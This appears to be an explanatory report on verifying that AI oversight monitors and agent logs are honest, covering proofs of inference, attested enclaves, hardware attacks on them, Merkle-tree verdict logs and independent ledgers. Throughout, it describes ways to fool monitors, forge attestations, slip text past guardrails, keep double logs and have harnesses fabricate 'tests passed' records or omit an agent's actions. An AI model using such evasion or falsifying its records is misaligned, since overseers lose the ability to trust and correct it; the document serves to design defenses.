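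Checking every token would still leave the computation behind the tokens to be checked. Song leaves open an attack called prefix collapse, which sets the model's internal values for the earlier part of a text to zero from some layer onwards. In his example, this removes about 70% of the work of reading the text, yet the checks might count only about 4% of the computation as wrong. Song considers the attack exotic, and nobody has measured its effect on the output. A provider trying to save money might avoid it for fear of ruining its answers, but that fear wouldn't deter an operator that wants its monitor to overlook something in the middle of a log.

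### Re-running a sample instead

A verifier who has the monitor and the session log can run the monitor again instead of relying on a proof. Each rerun takes about as much compute as the original run, so the compute needed for one proof would cover roughly 40 to 90 reruns.

Karvonen and colleagues show how to check the monitoring model's reply despite floating-point noise. Models often choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An operator and a verifier who use the same seed get the same random noise. The verifier feeds the log and the finished reply through the model in one pass and, at each position, subtracts the reported token's total from the highest total. If "4" has a total of 9.1 and the reported "2" has 3.0, the gap is 6.1. Honest runs picked the same token more than 98% of the time, and when they differed, there were usually only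 two or three candidates.

Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps separated an original model from one compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly. With 60-token replies, the customer would need about five sessions to detect this compression. But a single token usually carries too little information for a reliable decision, and an edited verdict may differ from the original in only one or two places. If the operator deletes the row for step 41, the gap is large where the monitor would have written "41" and the reply has "43". Later tokens may look normal again, because the model continues from the edited text.

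An oversight customer can look for that one large gap instead of averaging it away. She can also let the monitor write its own list, compare the two verdicts, and flag near ties for review. Both sides can avoid the noise by using the same hardware and software with a fixed order of operations, since the second run should then match the first exactly. Karvonen and colleagues consider this impractical across many commercial providers, but an operator could agree to it for a single monitor.

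Other methods compare compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, or activations, instead of its choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens with their version, but they warn that someone could write any text, run the model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. An operator could do this with an edited list of concerns.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires much less recomputation. The prover commits to the activations of every neuron in the model. The verifier picks a random output neuron, recomputes its activation from the neurons that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. The verifier follows a whole path because checks on isolated neurons often miss a false output, since discrepancies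 in the experiments tended to appear only in the later layers.

This takes the prover milliseconds. The paper has passed peer review, and its formal guarantee covers only an operator that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. It would not cover a monitor that had been retrained to overlook one particular password but otherwise behaved like the original. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, several attempts to forge a trace more directly failed.

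### Letting a sealed room do the checking

Re-running a monitor requires access to secrets that operators often refuse to share. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk nonprofit, proposes a way to re-run workloads without disclosing those secrets, for use in treaties between rival states. The verifier receives only signed hashes of the workloads, and the inspected side keeps the data. For each random sample, the inspected side enters the original records into an isolated computing facility on its own premises. The facility re-runs the workloads and releases only a finding in a format both sides have agreed on.

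The costs support MIRI's choice to hold zero-knowledge proofs in reserve. The paper's target is for verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the original run, that budget could re-run one workload in ten but prove only one in 500. A proof's advantage is that no one needs to guard it, whereas the sealed facility needs guards, inspections and several independently made computers that check one another.

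The plan also assumes an adversary that has to stay hidden, so that a single detected violation is enough to deter it. That assumption is reasonable for a state that would have to cheat many times to gain anything, but weaker for the operator in the billing case, which needs only one false "clear". The customer would do better to re-run the monitor on every session, or at least every session that matters to the contract, which she could probably afford if the monitor is small.

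The methods differ most in what the verifier has to see.

| Method | What the verifier has to see | What stays hidden from her |
|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | The reply and commitments to the weights and the log | The weights and, optionally, the log |
| Sable | The log, the reply and some internal values | Nothing reliably |
| FlashProve | The log and the reply | The weights |
| FlashProve-Next | The request and the visible reply | The weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning |
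| DiFR | The log, the reply, the weights and the random seed | Nothing |
| Lightweight proofs | The log, the reply, and the weights and activations along the sampled paths | The rest of the model |
| MIRI's sealed facility | Signed hashes and the agreed finding | The log, the reply and the weights |

A customer who is allowed to read the session log can re-run an open monitor herself and needs no proof. If she isn't allowed to read it, NanoZK is the only method in the table that keeps the log private without a guarded facility, but it is far from handling a useful monitor. For now, she would need the monitor to be run by an auditor whom both sides trust with the log, or on a machine that can attest to the code it ran.

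## Attested hardware as a substitute for proof

An operator can run its monitor in a trusted execution environment and give the customer a signed statement of which code ran there. The session log stays inside the protected area, so the customer in the billing case could check the verdict without reading the log. The operator also avoids a proof that takes dozens of times as much computing as the monitor. But the customer has to trust the company behind the hardware, and she needs to know who can physically reach the machine.

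### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check which program ran on a computer she can't inspect. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a private input *s* and returns *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). In the billing case, *f* would contain the monitor and the program that applies the verdict rules. The session number and the commitments to the log and rules would be *x*, the session log and the rules would be *s*, and the verdict would be *r*.

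1. The operator loads *f* into the protected area, called an enclave, which the rest of the machine cannot read or change.
2. The platform hashes the code as it loads. This hash is the measurement *m*.
3. The program runs and computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), which ties the output to the input.
4. The program asks the platform for an attestation. The platform signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the operator cannot obtain. A chain of certificates links that key to the platform's owner, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) for its Nitro Enclaves or Intel for its TDX technology.
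5. The customer checks that the signature leads back to the platform's owner, that *m* matches the measurement she computed from the source code, and that *d* matches the hash of the *x* and *r* she received.

The measurement identifies the program much as a zkVM's image ID does, so she or someone she trusts still has to read the source of *f*. The measurement covers only what the operator loaded at the start, so if the rules arrive later as data, *f* has to check them against *K*₂.

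An attestation also doesn't show how many times the program ran. An enclave that starts fresh each time has no record of earlier runs, so *f* should take its random seed from a number that the customer supplies once per session.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California used attestation to check whether an AI agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives, does and writes. Developers often claim that their agents do, but users can't tell whether the guardrail is switched on. The researchers built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people on services such as Telegram. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the enclave ran on AWS.

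Inside the enclave, the agent can reach its language model only through a small server that applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The measurement covers this server and the guardrail's code. The developer's part of the agent, such as its instructions, is loaded after the measurement and stays secret.

This arrangement could help an oversight system record the agent's actions, which a mathematical proof over a finished log cannot do. The attested code handles the agent's tool calls as they happen, so the operator cannot edit the record first. The company in the billing case could still run a second agent outside the enclave, and that agent's actions would not appear in the attested record.

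The researchers tested two guardrails. The first, Llama Guard 3, is a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. They ran it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The second, Loki, is an open-source fact-checker that picks out the claims in a reply and searches the web for evidence. They ran it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

| Test set | Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
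|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| ToxicChat | Generating the reply | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| FacTool-KBQA | Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| FacTool-KBQA | Generating the reply | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

The paper gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average 30%. These percentages are rough because individual times varied widely (the 2,828 ms figure has a spread of ±1,663 ms). Producing an attestation took another 98 ms. Checking one took 5 ms, compared with 17 seconds for FlashProve's proofs.

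The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary instance that can run OpenClaw. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, because a Nitro enclave has to hold everything in memory, including its copy of Linux. The extra cost is about $130 a month, which is small compared with the value of a sizable contract.

The researchers also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught every change, as any correct implementation of hashes and signatures would, so the trials mainly show that the researchers had connected the parts properly. No trial attacked the enclave itself, replaced an outside model, or tried to get harmful text past the guardrail.

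The demonstration on Telegram has a gap that these trials did not cover. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency and tells the agent to attest its answer. The agent advises against it and attaches an attestation, but this version hashes only the reply, not the question. A developer could therefore present a genuine reply as the answer to a question the agent was never asked. An operator could likewise present an attested "clear" as the verdict on a different input. The full design prevents this by including the input in the attestation.

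### A guardrail can run and still miss

On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of its warnings were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56. Loki did better at identifying false claims, with an F1 of 0.76. The attestation is equally valid whether Llama Guard 3 stops an unsafe message or lets it through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting or advertising their system as "proof of safety".

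Because the guardrail has to be open source for users to check the measurement, a malicious developer can test wording on a private copy until something passes, rather than rely on chance errors. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and then shows users a valid attestation.

The developer's secret part of the agent is another risk. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer and no executable code. That would be awkward for a coding agent like the one in the billing case, whose job is largely to run commands. Its tools would probably have to run in a separate enclave or outside the protected area.

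To address weak guardrails, Jin and colleagues propose that users accept attestations only for "best-practice" open-source guardrails. Researchers and users would agree on these through shared benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a system. Most users will never read a guardrail's code, so they would rely on this collective judgement.

The proposal deals well with a developer that attests to a useless guardrail, such as one that approves everything, but does much less about deliberate evasion. If thousands of agents use the same few guardrails, an attacker who finds a way past one can use it everywhere. Benchmarks also usually don't include text written to defeat the particular guardrail being tested. Regular red-teaming would help, but only if someone removes a guardrail from the list soon after testers break it, and the paper doesn't say who would do this.

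### Who the customer has to trust

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a protected processor can let one party run the chip, another secure it and a third control the data. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS both runs and secures the chip. It owns the machines, measures the code and vouches for the result. Jin and colleagues argue that this adds no new party when the agent already runs on AWS. The arrangement is also an improvement for the customer in the billing case, because AWS has no obvious interest in whether the software company's contract is renewed, though it would be a poor one if AWS had built the agent.

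She also has to trust any model that the attested code calls outside the enclave. Llama Guard 3 ran outside it, and the program sent it text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models. The program also reached GPT-5.1 through an outside connection. The attestation shows that the program requested a Llama Guard 3 judgement and followed the answer, but it would have looked the same if the host had served a cheaper model instead. The program can check the identity of the service it connects to, but not which model the service runs. An external model of this kind is an oracle in Chiesa and colleagues' sense.

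*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by running the model inside the enclave. The design is meant to let users verify that the model answering them is one an auditor has tested. The provider won't reveal the model's weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, so that the provider can't prepare the model for them. Each checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts its files so that only that enclave can open them.

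The method has up to three steps. If the model is too large, an enclave first compresses it and attests that the compressed version came from the original. An enclave then runs the audit and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Finally, when a user sends a request, an enclave checks that the loaded model's hash is in the log and attests to the model's reply together with its audit score.

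An oversight system could use the same method to keep its monitor secret from the operator. An auditor would encrypt the monitor for an enclave, and the customer would check its hash. The operator could no longer practise evading the monitor on a private copy, although it might learn something from the verdicts it saw.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and 202 on a GPU. The protection slowed the model by about 10%, and most of the delay came from having no GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

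Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the enclave, $2.61 on the ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which is actually the ratio for the ordinary processor. At the enclave's price, checking a session log of 2,000 tokens would cost about 12 cents, compared with perhaps a cent for a mathematical proof. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, which would make the hardware check cost roughly as much as the proof. Price alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer attestation for a small monitor. A better reason is that attestation can keep the log private while running the ordinary model.

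Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each verifier can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one platform could then expose the model or the test questions. The system is still a research prototype, and there appears to be no revised version of the paper.

### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves encrypt the data they keep in a computer's memory. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection. Each requires physical access to the server and a cheap device attached to its memory connection. A Georgia Tech and Purdue team developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

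| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | What the researchers broke | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Physical | Secrecy of protected data, including attestation keys | Not given here |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Brief or limited physical access to the motherboard | Protected memory, which they could read and change | Under €50 |
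| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, newer DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel's attestation keys and signing keys inside an AMD protected machine | Under $1,000 |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say that hobbyists could build the equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

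The stolen attestation keys matter most for oversight. Chuang and colleagues took one from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for any program, including one that never ran in an enclave, and the signature will pass the customer's check. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected GPUs while running AI workloads without protection.

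Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

The makers' position is consistent, because they designed these products for data centres whose owners guard the machines. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many people use the products so that they don't have to trust the machine's owner. The customer in the billing case is an example. If the software company keeps the server in its own building, it has physical access, control of the operating system and a motive to tamper. RAND repeats a supplier's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical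 access", and a customer who relied on that claim would be badly misled.

Someone relying on an attestation is in a better position if the operator rents the machine from a cloud provider and cannot touch it. The attestation then has to show where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. Intel advises users of attestation to understand how the platform is physically protected, and says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. The TEE.fail researchers name Intel, AMD and Nvidia products as their targets, but not the Nitro Enclaves that both prototypes used.

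*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that someone who controls the host software can forge attestations without physical access on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. A customer would be wise to refuse attestations from Milan processors.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has used attestation on a large scale in Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with approved software can read it. The device accepts a server only if the server's attested measurements match a release in a public append-only log. If the operator of an oversight system adopted the same rule, it could not run a more lenient monitor for one favoured agent without either listing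 that version in the public log or having customers' software reject the verdict.

Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software, so a release may appear in the log before outsiders can examine it. An inspection three months later does little for a user whose data has already leaked, and a customer would want to examine the monitor before renewing a contract. Apple also designs the chips in the original servers, runs those servers and writes the software on the device that checks them. Users therefore still depend on Apple, although outside inspection makes it harder for Apple to cheat unnoticed.

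Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for physical attacks. It takes high-resolution images of server components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the machines reach the data centre. It also hides the sender's identity from the systems that assign requests to servers, so an attacker who has compromised one server cannot steer a particular person's requests to it. An oversight system could similarly assign sessions to servers at random, which would stop an operator from directing an embarrassing session to a machine it had tampered with.

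On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new servers use Intel TDX and Nvidia's protected GPUs, both of which TEE.fail affected. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company does not rely on these technologies alone. Apple keeps an append-only list of the hardware in use, and for components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel key should therefore not be enough to pass off an unknown machine as part of the service. Apple said at the time that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

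Apple's openness has already led to the discovery of a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that outsiders can run the server software on a Mac, read the source code for some key components, and earn rewards of up to $1 million. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), published in July by the security company Sentry, reports a flaw in the software that sets up the servers. An attacker could use it to write files with full administrator rights and redirect operating data about AI requests to an outside server. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies the finder as Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder.

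The flaw was in software that Apple had released, so it would not have caused a mismatch with the public log. Selmanaj found the flaw because he could run and study the same software.

Outside auditors also examine how Apple sets up and protects the servers, and their latest report covers the year to 30 April 2026. Apple notes that the auditors give no opinion on the AI services running on those servers.

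## Detecting deleted and unrecorded violations

Apple's devices accept server software only if it appears in a public append-only log. An oversight system could keep its verdicts in the same kind of log, so that an operator could not later change a published "boundary violation" to "clear" without being noticed. But a log protects only the entries added to it, so if the operator leaves a step out of the session record, an outsider can discover the gap only from a second record of the same events.

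### A hash tree over eight verdicts

Append-only logs usually rely on a Merkle tree, the structure a zkVM uses to commit to its trace. Suppose the operator has issued eight verdicts, and the sixth is the "boundary violation" from the billing session. The table shows the operator's tree under the rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). Here *h*₆ is the hash of the sixth verdict, *h*₅₆ is the hash of *h*₅ and *h*₆ together, and so on.

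| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single verdicts | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆, *h*₇, *h*₈ |
| Pairs | *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ |
| Fours | *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈ |
| Root | *R*₈ = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈) |

The rules also require adding a 0 to the front of each verdict and a 1 to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a verdict.

Suppose the customer has the root *R*₈ and the billing verdict. To show her that the verdict is in the tree, the operator sends an inclusion proof, here the hashes *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. She hashes the verdict to get *h*₆, combines it with *h*₅ to get *h*₅₆, combines that with *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₆₇₈, and combines that with *h*₁₂₃₄, which should give *R*₈. If the operator had given her a different verdict from the one in the tree, she would get a different root.

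An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log of a million verdicts needs 20 hashes. PunkGo, a program that Zhang (2026) describes in *Right to History*, records an agent's actions in a Merkle tree. When its log has 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log held only the first six verdicts on Monday, and the customer saved its root, *R*₆ = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆). By Thursday the operator has added two more. It sends her *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, and she checks that

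H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆) = *R*₆  and  H(*h*₁₂₃₄, H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)) = *R*₈.

Both equations use the same *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆, so the first six verdicts must be the same in both trees. If the operator had changed the sixth verdict to "clear", *h*₅₆ would have changed too. The old value would satisfy only the first equation and the new value only the second.

### Missing verdicts and double logs

If the operator never adds the billing verdict, the other seven verdicts still have valid inclusion proofs. Every consistency proof is valid too, because no earlier tree contained the missing verdict. To find a gap, the customer needs the complete list of entries, which lets her rebuild the root herself, and a separate list of sessions to compare it with. If she pays per session, her invoices might serve as that second list.

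She also needs to know that everyone else sees the same log. An operator that publishes its own root can maintain two trees, one with "clear" for the customer and one with "boundary violation" for a regulator. Both trees grow only by proper additions, so every proof that either person requests is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can evade their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. In an oversight system, the operator would also have full control of the computer running Zhang's program, and so could stop the program, alter the stored events and rebuild the tree.

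The customer and the regulator could expose the double log by comparing roots, but they may not know of each other. Log witnesses can do the comparison for them. A witness is an outside organization that stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The witness receives only hashes, so the verdicts can stay confidential.

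Suppose there are five witnesses, and users accept a root only if four have countersigned it. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting roots accepted. If users required only three countersignatures, one dishonest witness could be enough, because the operator could show one tree to two honest witnesses and a conflicting tree to the other two.

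A public blockchain can serve the same purpose. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder for agent actions that writes a root to a blockchain after each batch of events. They tampered with logs of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits but missed a change to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. Only the blockchain version exposed a second, conflicting log, and it did so in all ten tests. With 100 events per batch, they estimate that recording 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum.

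The operator can still change events before anchoring them on the blockchain, and it can delay anchoring them. The customer and the regulator must also know which blockchain account belongs to the operator. Otherwise the operator could give each of them a different account that anchors a different log.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of public append-only logs protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate stating that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. A company called a certification authority signs the certificate. If an authority issues such a certificate to the wrong person, by mistake or under pressure, that person can impersonate the bank.

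Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to including the certificate, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without timestamps. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the logs make it hard to use one secretly.

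In September 2015, Google announced that the logs contained a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued the certificate, and Symantec said it was part of an internal test. Further problems with Symantec's certificates emerged, and in 2018 Chrome stopped trusting those issued under Symantec's old system.

The logs themselves sometimes fail. In 2021 a single bit changed in a hash stored by Yeti 2022, a log run by the company DigiCert. The log's entries then no longer matched the root it had signed, and it had to stop accepting certificates. The cause was probably a hardware fault, but tampering could have produced the same mismatch. An honest operator could face the same problem with a log of verdicts, so keeping copies with other organizations would be wise.

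By 2026 the system was becoming harder to run. Certificates now expire sooner, so authorities issue more of them, and signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much larger than current ones. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,420 bytes for one such signature, compared with 64 bytes for a common current type. Browser policies often require timestamps from at least two logs, each with its own signature. With the larger signatures, two timestamps and the signature on the certificate would add 7,260 bytes.

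Their proposal, a draft internet standard from July 2026 with authors at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, reverses the order of signing and logging. Today, an authority signs a certificate and then submits it to logs that other organizations may run. Under the draft, it would first add the certificate to its own log and then ask outside cosigners to check and countersign the log. The finished certificate would contain an inclusion proof and the countersignatures. Some cosigners would also keep a full copy of the log.

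An oversight operator could use the same arrangement, keeping its own log of verdicts and having outsiders countersign it. But two features of Certificate Transparency would be missing. The victim of a false certificate can spot it in the log as an unexpected entry, while a hidden violation leaves no entry to find. Certification authorities also have a strong reason to log everything, because browsers may reject unlogged certificates, whereas an agent's session works just as well without being logged.

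### The tree in Mnemom's product

Garden writes that Mnemom keeps its verdicts in the same structure as Certificate Transparency, but the two trees treat odd numbers differently. With six verdicts there are three pairs, *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄ and *h*₅₆. In Certificate Transparency, *h*₅₆ has no partner at that level and moves up unchanged. Mnemom's program pairs it with a copy of itself, which gives the root H(*h*₁₂₃₄, H(*h*₅₆, *h*₅₆)). A list of eight verdicts in which the fifth and sixth appear twice has exactly the same root. (The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built also duplicates the last entry when a batch does not fill the tree.)

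The same ambiguity caused a flaw in Bitcoin, whose transaction tree also duplicates odd nodes. Until developers fixed it in 2012, an attacker could repeat some transactions in a valid block without changing its root. Computers that received the altered copy rejected it, recorded its identifier as invalid, and then rejected the genuine block because it had the same identifier.

The harm to Mnemom's customers would be smaller. Suppose one of the first four of six verdicts is a violation and the other five are clean. The clean share is 83%, but an operator could present the longer list, which has the same root, and claim 88%. The operator could not hide the violation this way, and anyone who compared the verdicts' identifiers would notice the repeats. An operator can prevent the problem by signing the number of verdicts together with the root. Mnemom's certificates state the size of the tree,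 but Garden does not list it among the fields the signature covers.

A more serious gap is that a customer can't tell a deleted verdict from an added one without a consistency proof. Garden argues that deleting a verdict would change the root, so existing inclusion proofs would no longer match it, but adding a verdict has the same effect. Garden lists functions that let outsiders get the current root and inclusion proofs, but none for consistency proofs. To check for deletions, a customer who had saved an old root would have to obtain the full list of verdicts and rebuild both trees.

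### An agent program that falsifies its own log

Even a perfect tree cannot expose an event that nobody recorded, such as the hidden third email in Zhao and colleagues' argument. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second record helps. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass a model's instructions to its tools, return the results, and usually write the record of what happened. They used a language model to read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

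In their simplest test, the researchers modified aider, an open-source coding harness, to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The researchers had also given aider a hash chain over its record. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider had computed it from the false record.

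A separate ledger, which aider could not change, recorded the same runs from outside. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged each process that started and each file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with aider's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as a possible omission and anything found only in the record as a possible fabrication. The comparison detected all 28 falsehoods and raised no alarm on 28 unaltered aider records.

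This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had planted and used only one harness. In harder tests, they took finished records from up to five harnesses and removed, changed or added one item in each.

| Agent's model | Harnesses | When the researchers fixed the rules | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged for invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5 | Partly after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
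| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | The other 2 | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The comparison needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through the ledger. For example, it may record the output of the last command in a session without sending it to the model. With only the three exemptions the researchers named in advance, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered DeepSeek records. They reduced this to one by adding exemptions after reading some of the records, so the GPT-5.5 results are better evidence of how often false alarms would occur.

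A dishonest harness can also use each exemption to hide alterations. One of the two alterations missed in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last output of a session. The other half of the ledger recorded only that command's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and not the output text.

The researchers then gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record did. The researchers changed one line of the software so that each ledger entry could account for only one entry in the record. This stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from another harness.

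The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, had left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. In nearly all these cases, the model had sent several calls at once or used a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. SWE-agent rejected the calls without recording them or the rejections. The agent never carried them out, so the records omitted no completed actions. But an attempt to use a stolen password could go unrecorded in the same way, and a customer might want to know about it.

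A monitor that reads only the harness's record is unlikely to notice such gaps. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, so its doubts did little to distinguish them. People did no better on a related task. Twenty volunteers read altered records in groups of three, and a majority of the group recognized the alteration in only 37% of cases.

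### Who keeps the second record

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In the billing case, the operator is the party under suspicion, so a ledger on its own servers would be no more independent than the session log. The operator could delete step 41 from both, and the two records would still match.

The company that provides the agent's model may have a third copy of the model calls. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. In the billing case, such a copy would include the agent's instruction to log in with the administrator's password. The customer would need the operator's permission or a legal order to see it, because the operator holds the account.

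She also couldn't treat a missing copy as proof that a call never happened. In the second set of runs, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An operator that wanted to keep a session out of one provider's records could also run it through another provider or on its own model.

Logging only the model traffic would not catch every falsified record. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a harness change failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them. The model traffic then contained the same false results as the record. The process log contained the real exit codes, so it exposed all 11 cases in which there had been a failing result to change. An independent recorder for the billing session would likewise have to log what happened in the database as well as the messages between the agent and its model.

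### No record, no action

An operator can keep a violation out of the record by switching off the recorder while it happens. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a design in which switching off the recorder would also stop the agent. The agent can use its tools only through a gateway, a separate program that checks each request against the agent's permissions. The gateway records each action in an append-only store before allowing it, and refuses the action if it cannot reach the store.

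A record written before an action cannot contain the action's result. For step 41, it would show that the agent asked to log in with the administrator's password and that the gateway allowed it, but not whether the login worked. The operator would need a second entry for the outcome, and the agent could already have done damage by the time that entry was found to be missing.

The resulting record, which Muruaga calls complete, covers only actions that pass through the gateway. If the agent can write and run a script that connects directly to the database, the gateway will record at most the script, not the login. Dai and colleagues prevented this in their GPT-5.5 runs by isolating each run's network so that outside connections had to go through the ledger's logging software. No other outside connection succeeded in the first 84 runs. The operator could still start a second agent on a different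 machine.

Muruaga's hash chain also doesn't show whether someone has removed its most recent entries, so he recommends regularly publishing the latest hash. His guarantees assume that nobody tampers with the gateway, the store or the signing keys. That is reasonable for the threat he considers, a misbehaving agent, but not for an operator that owns all three. For the billing case, a third party would have to run the gateway, or it would have to run on attested hardware. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attestation as future work for their recorder.

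### Numbering the entries

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make omissions visible in the record itself. Recorders outside the agents' control would be placed at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to an agent's memory, and task handoffs between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries in order. If someone removes entry 41, the numbers jump from 40 to 42, and the system can raise an alarm as soon as entry 42 arrives.

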